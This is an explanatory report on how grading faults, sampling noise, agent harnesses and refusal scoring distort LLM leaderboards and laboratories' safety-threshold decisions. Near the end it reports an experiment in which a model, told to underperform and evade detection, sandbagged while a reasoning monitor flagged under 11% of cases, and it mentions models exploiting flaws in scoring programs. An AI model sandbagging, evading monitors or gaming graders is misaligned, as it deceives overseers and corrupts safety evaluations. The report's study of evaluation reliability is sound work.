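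Individual faults can affect models less evenly. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page recorded a grading fault in one problem. Re-grading stored solutions gave credit to five entries, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. Another problem was misstated, and after the correction only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved it. Those two entries gained about 4 percentage points from the two repairs, because the private Tier 4 set has only 48 problems.

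Removing medical exam questions with disputed reference answers barely changed the ranking of twelve models in *From Small to Large* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 examined the reference answers to 612 questions without seeing how the tested models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, checked every objection and 125 survived. Without those questions, every model's accuracy rose by two to three points. The only change in the order was that DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, previously tied at 86.83%, ended up 0.3 points apart. Because the audit relied on AI models, it may have missed mistakes that such models share.

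MMLU had a similar audit in December 2026. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. They found wrong reference answers in 63 of 69 disputed cases, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Those counts alone don't show that any two models changed places. Correcting 63 answers can move a model's score by at most 1.2 points, and models that gave the same answer gain together. Two models could swap places only if their scores were close and they had answered several of the 63 questions differently.

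An earlier study estimated that a much higher share of MMLU questions, 6.49%, contain errors, and found that accounting for them could change rankings in the worst-affected subjects. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic language model, cites that estimate and describes its own audit, which removed 5.3% of 69,168 test items. The share removed ranged from 0.6% on one test to 18.2% on another, so a low average error rate doesn't mean that a particular test has few errors. The audit also misses faults in questions where all the selected models give the reference answer, which can happen when they have memorized a wrong one.

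Errors in test materials can also affect the order. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which models translate questions into database queries. According to the audit, correcting the questions and reference queries could change the ranking of methods.

### Why models a point apart swap places

Even with perfect grading, a model may rank first by luck, because a different set of similar questions could have put another model first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *SOTA or Luck?*, using the recorded results of 173 entries on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the entries on them. They did this 5,000 times to get a range of ranks for each entry. An entry's 80% rank interval leaves out roughly the best tenth and the worst tenth of its ranks.

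Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, and both ran Claude 4.5 Opus in different agent software. Each had a rank interval from first to sixth, and they ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, only slightly more often than the third entry (26.4%). Thirteen entries formed a top tier, meaning that their intervals all had at least one place in common. Each draw uses fewer tasks than the full test because ordinary resampling is unreliable when scores are nearly tied. Smaller draws are noisier, so the intervals are probably somewhat wider than fresh sets of 500 tasks would produce.

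Luck also inflates the winning score, because an entry is more likely to come first when the tasks happen to suit it. Xu and colleagues estimate this inflation at 0.9 points for the two leaders. During 2025, the top score on this test rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. With differences this small, the leading agent's fall from first place to fifth under SWE-ABS's stricter tests is an unremarkable change of rank, but the 16.6 points it lost are far more than luck would explain.

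The same arithmetic applies to a change of grader. Two models one percentage point apart on a 500-question test differ by five questions. Suppose a new grader changes 2% of each model's marks, 20 in all, and each change is equally likely to help either model. The order flips if the changes help the trailing model at least six more times than the leading one, which has a probability of about 13%. If the grader changes 10% of the marks, the probability is 31%. Even with the 2% change, a table with ten separate pairs this close has about a 75% chance of at least one swap.

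A ten-point lead on a 500-question test is 50 questions, and random changes to 10% of the marks would almost never overturn it. Only a fault that mainly affects one model could overturn it, such as an extractor that can't read boxed answers. A swap between models ten points apart is therefore much stronger evidence of such a fault than a dozen swaps between models one point apart.

Close scores are common at the top of leaderboards. Xu and colleagues found more than one entry in the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined. On one benchmark with only 50 tasks, the top tier contained 19 of 81 models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) found neighboring agents statistically tied on two further leaderboards. The rank intervals assume the recorded marks are correct, so they don't include uncertainty about the grader.

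### Agent software and failed requests

Choices other than grading also affect scores. In December 2025, Epoch AI collected examples from its own experiments and from model developers. In the table, an interface is the set of commands a harness uses to send requests to a model, and tau-bench is a test of customer-service agents.

| What changed | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and sampling settings | GPQA-Diamond | 74% to 80% for gpt-oss, within chance |
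| OpenAI's newer interface in place of its standard one | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3% |
| MiniMax's own interface in place of the standard one | tau-bench | 23 points |
| Agent software | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking |

On CORE-Bench, better agent software raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 36 points, and correcting the grades added 17. A broken grader can distort scores by more than 17 points, since Verma's three rules for finding the answer gave identical text scores that differed by up to 36 points. Once a grader reads most answers properly, further improvements tend to change scores by a few points, which is less than the effect of agent software but often more than the gap between the leading models.

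Many harnesses mark an answer wrong when the company hosting the model returns an error or cuts off the response. On the old version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI counted 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's 290 responses on Tiers 1–3 as incorrect after at least ten retries each. The model scored 38%, but its accuracy was about 39.4% on the 280 problems where it returned a response, so the errors may have lowered its score by about 1.4 points.

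Grok 4 had errors on 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, a much larger share, but it solved only one problem in total. At that rate, eight more attempts would probably not have produced another correct answer. Errors could lower scores more if requests fail more often during longer reasoning, because the model may be making progress on those problems.

Published examples are a poor guide to how often the order changes, because researchers have more reason to publish when a different grader produces a new leader than when it leaves the ranking the same. None of the studies of reordering chose its tests and graders at random, so counting them can't show what share of leaderboards have the wrong order. The re-scoring of the Open LLM Leaderboard and the FrontierMath revision covered entire tables, so they were less selective about models, but people undertook both because they had already found faults.

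### Working back to the true accuracy

The earlier score formula, *s* = *w* + *a*(1 − *m* − *w*), can also run backwards, from the observed score *s* to the true accuracy *a*, if someone knows the miss rate *m* and the false acceptance rate *w*. Subtracting *w* from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives

*a* = (*s* − *w*)/(1 − *m* − *w*).

With *s* = 72%, *m* = 10% and *w* = 0, the estimate is 0.72/0.90, or 80%.

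That was model A in the earlier example. Model B had a true accuracy of 76%, a miss rate of 2% and a score of 74.5%. Correcting B's score with its own miss rate returns it to 76% and restores the right order. Correcting both scores with the average miss rate of 6% would give A 76.6% and B 79.2%, leaving them in the wrong order. The correction can repair a ranking only if each model's error rates are estimated separately.

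Estimating the grader's error rates requires human labels. If people identify *n* correct answers from a model and the grader rejected a share *m* of them, the 95% margin of error on *m* is about 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*). The table applies this formula to model A, assuming the labels come from a separate set of similar questions. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

| Correct answers labeled | Margin on a miss rate of 10% | Resulting margin on the corrected score |
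|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±5.2 points |
| 385 | ±3.0 points | ±2.7 points |
| 865 | ±2.0 points | ±1.8 points |
| 3,460 | ±1.0 point | ±0.9 points |

Finding 385 correct answers from a model that is right 80% of the time requires labeling about 480 responses. The roughly 95 wrong answers among them can be used to estimate *w*. If the grader accepted none of them, *w* is probably below about 3%, and an error of that size would change the corrected score by less than a point.

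Even with a sample of this size for each model, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 3.8 points, nearly as large as A's true lead of 4 points.

Labeling the responses under evaluation often takes less work. Suppose model A answered 1,000 questions and the grader rejected 280 of the responses. Any correct answers that the grader missed are among those 280. If people check 100 of them at random and find 29 correct answers, about 81 of the 280 should be correct, which puts A's accuracy at 80% with a margin of about 2 points. This assumes that the grader accepted no wrong answers, so someone also has to check a sample of the accepted ones. On a small test like GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, it may be simplest to check every response.

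The formula can also return impossible values. For example, a score of 95% with an estimated miss rate of 10% gives an accuracy of 106%. This can happen by chance with a small sample, or because the labeled questions were harder to grade than the ones on the test. Error rates depend on the kind of question and answer as well as on the grader.

### Correcting the gap between two models

Correcting two scores separately can make the difference between them less accurate. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows this with web agents, which are models that carry out tasks on websites. Judge models graded stored records of Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempting the same 300 tasks under two rules. Under the first rule, the judges decided whether the agent had probably succeeded, and under the stricter second rule, whether the record supported success. The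 judges' instructions and evidence were otherwise the same.

| Judge and screenshots supplied | Claude's lead, probable success | Claude's lead, supported success |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, last one | 8.33 points | 1.33 points |
| Astra, up to three | 7.00 points | 3.33 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, last one | 6.00 points | 4.83 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to three | 7.17 points | 3.83 points |
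| Kimi K2.5, last one | 9.50 points | 7.50 points |

Claude stayed ahead in every row. The reduction in its lead was by far the largest in the first row, which is the paper's main example, and in two of the other rows it could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the wording of the question can remove most of a lead, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

Letting Astra also answer "unresolved" helped explain the small lead. Astra judged that the record supported success in 14.3% of Claude's attempts and 13.0% of Qwen's, and failure in 62.5% and 74.3%, respectively. Many more of Claude's attempts were unresolved. In one task, the agent had to select the product in the second row and second column of a page. Claude did so and Qwen clicked the wrong product, but the original record did not show where each product was on the page. Astra passed both agents under the lenient rule and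 neither under the strict one. After Wang and colleagues added the positions, Astra passed only Claude under both rules.

Correcting for grading errors requires a standard for what counts as success, and statistics cannot determine whether that standard should be human experts' assessments or the automatic checks built into the benchmarks. On the same 300 pairs, Claude led by 10.67 points under the experts' assessments and by 0.67 points under the automatic checks.

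Wang and colleagues then treated the automatic checks as correct and adjusted each agent's score for the judge's two error rates, which they estimated from separate labeled tasks. The table shows the estimation errors for Astra under the strict rule. A minus sign means the estimate is too low.

| Estimate | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's score | −6.50 points | −1.52 points |
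| Claude's score | −5.83 points | +5.37 points |
| Claude's lead | +0.67 points | +6.89 points |

The correction moved both scores closer to the truth, Claude's only slightly, but made the estimated lead much less accurate. Before the correction, the judge underrated both agents by similar amounts, so subtracting one score from the other removed most of the error. Afterward, one score was too low and the other too high, so their errors added up in the subtraction. In some other settings, the scores and the lead all improved, so correcting each score separately is unreliable but not always harmful.

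Their alternative estimates the lead directly. People label both agents' attempts at 50 randomly chosen tasks, 100 labels in all, and the judge grades both agents on all 300. The estimated lead is

labeled lead + *β* × (judge's lead on all tasks − judge's lead on the 50 tasks).

Suppose Claude leads by 14 points on the 50 tasks according to the human labels. According to the judge, it leads by 12 points on those tasks but only 8 on all 300. The sample therefore seems to contain too many tasks that suit Claude, and the estimate should be lowered. The size of the correction depends on the weight *β*, the slope of a line fitted through the 50 tasks, which measures how strongly the judge's differences between the agents track the human ones. With *β* = 0.5, the estimate is 14 + 0.5 × (8 − 12) = 12 points.

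A judge's constant bias toward Claude cancels out because it appears in both of the judge's leads. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, its weight will tend to be near zero, and the estimate will be roughly the labeled lead alone.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 pairs from the 300 and compared the estimates with the full set of human assessments. Using the judge reduced the mean squared error by 17% to 37%, depending on the judge, the rule and the screenshots. By the usual sampling formula, matching that error without a judge would take about 58 to 72 labeled pairs, so the method saves some labeling but can't replace it. Although the human assessments put Claude more than 10 points ahead, the 95% interval identified the leader in only 48% to 62% of the draws with the judge and 41% without it.

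The estimator could also be used on reasoning tests, since nothing in it is specific to web agents. People would label two models' answers to the same 50 questions, and the existing grader would label the remaining answers. Detecting a lead of one or two points would take far more than 50 labeled pairs of answers.

### What to publish with a score, and what it costs

Some useful disclosures take little work. A harness can count, for each model, how many responses had no extractable answer, hit the length limit or failed because of a hosting error. Publishing these counts would have exposed many of the worst reorderings, because a model can't be ranked fairly when the grader finds no answer in half of its responses. Reporting the grader's exact version and settings is also easy.

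Other people can apply a different grading rule if a test's makers store and release the models' responses. This mainly requires storage space when the test is public, but releasing responses to a private test can reveal its questions, and Epoch AI has made only 12 FrontierMath problems public. The makers of a private test can still score the stored responses under two reasonable rules and publish both results.

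Graders also need testing. A simple test is to submit some answers known to be right and some known to be wrong, then check the marks. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, an audit of the program that graded code found four defects. One set of tests was defined but never called, and another was stored in a form that never ran. Submitting a deliberately wrong program would have exposed faults like these in minutes. The paper withholds its results for code because the grader had changed again since the corrected scores were calculated.

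Human labeling takes the most time. Checking 100 rejected responses at five minutes each takes about eight hours per model. That is manageable for school mathematics, but a single FrontierMath problem can take a specialist days. Auditing the questions is also slow. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* notes that MMLU has about 14,000 questions and proposes a method for finding suspect ones efficiently, including those where the grader rejects "4.00" because the reference answer is "4". Methods like this reduce the number of questions people must read, but people still have to decide whether the model or the grader is right.

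Any leaderboard could print rank intervals or group its models into tiers, because both need only the marks it already has. Narrowing the intervals takes many more tasks. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the luck in the winning score takes about four times as many, which for GPQA-Diamond would mean almost 800 questions.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that there should be "no leaderboard without an audit trail". For a coding benchmark, the trail would report what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what the makers did to keep the answers out of training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a second score for that part. Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for publishing the conclusions of its two SWE-bench audits without the labels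 for individual tasks. Without them, outsiders can't remove the same faulty tasks and recalculate the ranking.

Ganhotra wants the same standard applied to companies' internal tests, which are even harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the test's contents or vetting. Changing the grader has often moved scores by more than that 4.6-point gain.

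## Safety thresholds that laboratories draw from scores

Before releasing a model, an AI laboratory checks whether the model has reached a capability threshold that calls for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help a beginner make a known biological weapon. Grading errors affect this check differently from a leaderboard, because the check depends on how capable the model is rather than on how it compares with other models.

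### Why an error shared by every model still matters

Suppose a company sets a threshold of 75% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a model's true accuracy is 80%. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the model scores 72%, below the threshold. If the grader rejects the same share of every other model's correct answers, the ranking is still right, so comparing the models would not reveal the problem. The faults that Epoch AI corrected in version 2 of FrontierMath had roughly this effect.

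A model looks less dangerous than it is when the grader rejects correct answers, and more dangerous when the grader accepts wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 76% if the grader accepted a fifth of its wrong answers. The company would then add unnecessary safeguards, which is usually a less serious mistake than leaving out necessary ones.

The position of the cut-off determines which kind of error is more likely to put a model on the wrong side of it. The table uses three cut-offs from OpenAI's biology tests, treated as fixed levels of true accuracy. It shows how high each error rate must be, if the other is zero, to move a model whose true accuracy is 5 points from the cut-off to the wrong side.

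| Cut-off | Miss rate that hides a model 5 points above | False acceptance rate that lifts a model 5 points below |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 13.9% | 6.8% |
| 54% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| 80% | 5.9% | 20.0% |

A model that scores near a low cut-off gets most questions wrong, so the grader has many chances to mark a wrong answer correct. Near a high cut-off, most answers are correct, and marking correct answers wrong distorts the score more.

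A company that knows its grader's error rates can use the earlier score formula to adjust the cut-off instead of the scores. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a cut-off of 75% becomes 67.5%, and the model that scored 72% is above it.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, High means a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Critical means it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help.

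OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an "indicative threshold" for each of the four tests it uses for High. All four thresholds come from human experts. GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused to answer, so OpenAI also reports the score with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31%, about the 80th-percentile expert | 55.78% | 63.11% |
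| ProtocolQA with free answers, 108 questions | 54%, the 80th-percentile expert | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 multiple-choice questions | 80%, the experts' consensus answers | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 short-answer questions | 36.4%, the 80th-percentile expert | 48.44% | 63.46% |

If refusals count as correct, Astra scores above three of the four cut-offs. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution, but said that laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion. OpenAI gives no rule for how many tests a model must pass. In July 2025, it had also treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model met OpenAI's definition.

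The tests for Critical biology ask models to predict laboratory measurements, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. The grader compares the predicted numbers with the measured ones, so it doesn't have to interpret wording. The cut-offs are much less certain. OpenAI describes three of the four as difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four. On a test of how well modified viral shells package their contents, for example, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the measurements, against a cut-off of 0.600.

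OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cybersecurity by what a model can do, without setting a score. The model must find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The decision that Astra meets this threshold drew on automated tests and on trials in which OpenAI's experts watched the model compromise a browser and an operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Deciding what these results meant together required judgment, even if the grader had been more accurate.

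The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's next models, separates tests used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments", making it easier to see which scores bear on the threshold. According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. Astra is the first model above that threshold that OpenAI has released to the public.

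### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Anthropic has moved further away from numerical cut-offs. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an earlier stage of this move. The company had set benchmark scores in advance, and if a model scored below them, it could easily rule out that the model could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.5 roughly reached those scores. Anthropic then surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could fully do such a job. Based on the survey and other impressions of the model's work, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 was below the safety threshold. The company predicted that such decisions would increasingly depend on expert judgment.

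By autumn 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 means it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 5.5 built on its decision about Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is a reasonable way to use results when no score corresponds to being able to replace an expert. But a mistake about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5, even if Anthropic graded every answer from the newer model correctly.

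Anthropic does use a number for AI research, a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI, and it reports that its internal measures do not show such a doubling. The number applies to the speed of progress rather than a test score, and deciding how much of a speed-up AI caused takes judgment. *Overview*, a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an earlier case in which growth in an index of model capabilities sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where analysts split the trend. The result could therefore fall on either side of a doubling. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research, so its decision did not depend on the choice of split.

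The thresholds can also change, and not everyone accepts the resulting judgments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Another set of third-party notes, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, describes version 3.0 of the company's policy as putting less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects strongly to Anthropic's treatment of automated AI research in its newest system card.

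Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model becomes dangerous, and uses "early warning" tests with alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches those levels. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, choosing them because they were among the most detailed available.

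An early alert also partly protects against grading errors. If the dangerous level in the opening example were 75% and the alert were set at 65%, the model that scored 72% would trigger it. The alert only helps if the company then looks more closely. The 10-point margin would also be too small if the grader missed a fifth of the correct answers.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI's virology questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Anthropic has also used the VCT to test for CB-1. Each question describes a problem in a laboratory, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A response gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

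If a question has six statements and only A, C and E are true, the responses "A, C" and "A, C, E, F" both score zero, although each judges five of the six statements correctly. Random guessing rarely works under this rule. Flipping a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024.

The expert scores are low by the standards of ordinary exams. OpenAI reports that 36 virologists averaged 22.1% and that the 78th-percentile expert scored 30.8%, which it rounds to 31% and uses as an estimate for the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%, well above that estimate, even with every refusal counted as wrong.

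SecureBio's own tests gave similar results. An early version of GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the questions it answered. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the next model's score as about 61%, also excluding refused questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

A rule that gave credit for each statement would make the model's lead look smaller. The conversion below assumes that every question has five statements and that errors are independent and equally likely on each statement. The figures are only an illustration, because the actual questions vary in length and errors probably cluster.

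| | All statements must be right | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 22.1% | 74% |
| OpenAI's cut-off | 31% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.78% | 89% |

The model's lead over the average expert falls from 34 points to 15, but the model stays above the cut-off because the same rule applies to everyone. The old 31% cut-off would be meaningless if a company kept it after changing the scoring rule, since someone flipping a coin for each statement would score about 50%.

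SecureBio wrote VCT-v2, a version of VCT designed to make shortcuts harder. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on it, almost the same as on the original, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. These shortcuts therefore seem to explain little of either model's performance. That makes VCT look more reliable than WMDP-Bio, whose answer options often give the answer away.

The all-or-nothing rule makes the test sensitive to errors in the reference answers. If 2% of the statements had the wrong reference mark, fully correct responses would be marked wrong on almost 10% of five-statement questions and 18% of ten-statement questions. But such errors would lower the experts' scores too. Dividing by 0.904 to correct for 9.6% of correct responses being marked wrong would raise the 31% cut-off to about 34% and Astra's score to about 62%, so the decision would be the same.

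### ProtocolQA without the options

ProtocolQA is a dataset in LAB-Bench, a benchmark from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, describes the resulting problem, and asks how to fix it. OpenAI turned 108 of these multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions by removing the list of possible fixes, which a person in a laboratory wouldn't have. It considers the short-answer versions harder and more realistic.

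Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the baseline. Their 80th percentile score was 54%. With only 19 people, that figure depends mostly on the fourth- and fifth-best scores, so replacing a few participants could have moved the cut-off noticeably.

In its description of the test, OpenAI gives the number of questions and the expert baseline, but not how it grades the free answers. A grader has to decide whether to accept a fix that would work but differs from the reference answer. For example, if a cake burned and the reference answer is to lower the oven temperature, a shorter baking time might be equally good. A strict grader would reject that answer, but a grader lenient enough to accept it might also accept advice too vague to help.

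Astra scored below the cut-off on only one of the four High tests, ProtocolQA, so that test's grading deserves the closest look. If 54% is treated as a fixed level of true accuracy, marking about 23% of correct answers wrong would be enough to hide that the model had reached it. With refusals counted as correct, about 17% would be enough. These miss rates are high for a good judge model, though *Checking the Checkers* found even higher ones for fixed rules on general science questions.

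If OpenAI graded the scientists' answers in the same way, the grader would have missed many of their correct answers too, and the true cut-off would be above 54%. The result would then be wrong only if the grader missed a much larger share of the model's correct answers than of the scientists'.

A score near 41% on 108 questions also has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points from the choice of questions. Astra's ordinary score is 12.6 points below the cut-off, but its score with refusals counted as correct is only 8.6 points below, so the model might reach the cut-off on a different set of similar questions. This wouldn't have changed OpenAI's decision to treat it as High.

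OpenAI kept using both formats. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published in October 2026, lists among its evaluations open-ended ProtocolQA and the virology test in which models select several statements.

### What to do with a refusal

Of the scoring rules in OpenAI's biology tests, the one for refusals has the clearest effect. On the test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as correct. The 80% cut-off lies between these scores. The difference implies that Astra refused about 27% of the questions or gave deliberately incomplete answers to them.

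SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores altogether. Applying that rule to OpenAI's figures gives the following results.

| Test and cut-off | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

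Only the tacit knowledge test crosses the threshold when the grading of refusals changes. Counting refusals as wrong would be a poor choice for a capability threshold, because a refusal shows that the model has learned to decline, and a user who got around that training might still obtain the answer. Counting them as correct gives an upper limit, since the model would probably get some of those questions wrong. Leaving them out assumes that the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, which may be false if it mostly refuses the hardest or most dangerous ones.

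OpenAI chose the upper limit to get a conservative estimate. It also warns that some large changes in its scores come mainly from safety training. Without this warning, a reader comparing Astra's 63.33% with an older model's score could conclude that Astra knew less, when it was only refusing more often.

For the Critical tests, OpenAI avoids most of this problem by running versions of the model without the usual refusal training. This takes more effort than changing a formula, but it measures the missing answers instead of making an assumption about them.

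### Code that passes tests and code that people would accept

Thresholds for AI research raise the opposite concern. Automated tests can check that code works, but a researcher must also choose the right problem and write code that others can use.

In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects, then assessed the same code with both the developers' tests and human review. The model passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of its work was ready to merge. Common problems included missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. The gap between the two results is large, though 18 tasks are too few to give a precise success rate and the model is now old.

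METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March 2026 with patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of them. METR cautioned that this doesn't prove a basic limit on the models' abilities, because the models had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human developer would.

Many of these patches did what the tests required, so accepting them isn't necessarily a grading error if the goal is to test for working code. But it is an error if the score is used to measure how much of a developer's work a model can do, and high scores then overstate the model's ability. Low scores are still useful, because a model that fails even the automated tests is unlikely to satisfy a demanding reviewer.

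METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also depends on grading. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls with each doubling of *t*.

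The grading of disputed runs can change the horizon a great deal. Some models exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR counts the runs in which it detects this as failures. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and *β* is 0.7, so that its success rate falls from 50% on four-hour tasks to 33% on eight-hour ones. If counting the disputed runs as successes raised the four-hour rate to 60%, and raised the odds of success by the same factor at other lengths, the horizon would rise by almost 50%, to about six hours, because the curve is fairly flat.

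METR now also relies on other evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it could no longer use them to set an upper limit on the model's ability. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Part of the evidence came from a more open-ended task, on which the model chose poorly between measures of success.

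For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) reviewed evidence that included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests supplemented this evidence. In November, METR (2026) described Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The restriction to verifiable tasks is important because models may improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to grade.

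These assessments are not fully independent of Anthropic, which supplied much of the information for the last two and could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text.

OpenAI still uses test scores for its self-improvement threshold. One test contains 41 real bugs from the company's research that each took researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a few misgraded solutions could put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. OpenAI has also stopped using an older self-improvement test, partly because some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

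### Do these errors matter in practice?

One reason for doubt is that a human baseline cancels much of the grading error. If the same grader marks experts and models with the same miss rate and false acceptance rate, then by the earlier formula the better of the two still has the higher expected score, just as in a ranking of models. In the opening example, if the 75% cut-off were a human expert's true accuracy, the faulty grader would give the expert 67.5% and the model 72%.

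This is a good argument for baselines like OpenAI's, but it requires the judge model to make grading errors at the same rate for people and AI models. A judge model might recognize a correct answer more reliably in a model's long explanation than in a scientist's short note, or the reverse. The baseline can also become outdated if a company replaces its judge model and rescores only the new AI system, because the experts' answers were graded by the old judge. Keeping those answers and rescoring them with the new judge would be an inexpensive fix.

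Combining tests also helps if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of putting a model on the wrong side of a threshold, and a company follows the majority. The chance of a wrong decision is then 2.8%. But if one fault affects all three tests, the chance stays at 10%. Such a fault could come from a shared harness, judge model or rule for refusals. Astra's refusals, for example, lowered its ordinary scores on all four High tests.

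Another objection is that poor elicitation, meaning a failure to get a model to show its full ability, may lower scores more than grading errors do. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound for this reason. In one experiment, it told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on questions from WMDP, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A grader would have to mark almost 19% of correct answers wrong to lower the score that much. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions on which the model had underperformed.

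This experiment shows what the model can do when instructed, but it doesn't measure how often the model underperforms on its own. It still supports the view that grading isn't the largest possible source of error. However, poor elicitation and correct answers that the grader misses both lower the score, so their effects add up. Grading faults are also much easier to fix, because a company can rescore stored responses without finding a better way to prompt the model.

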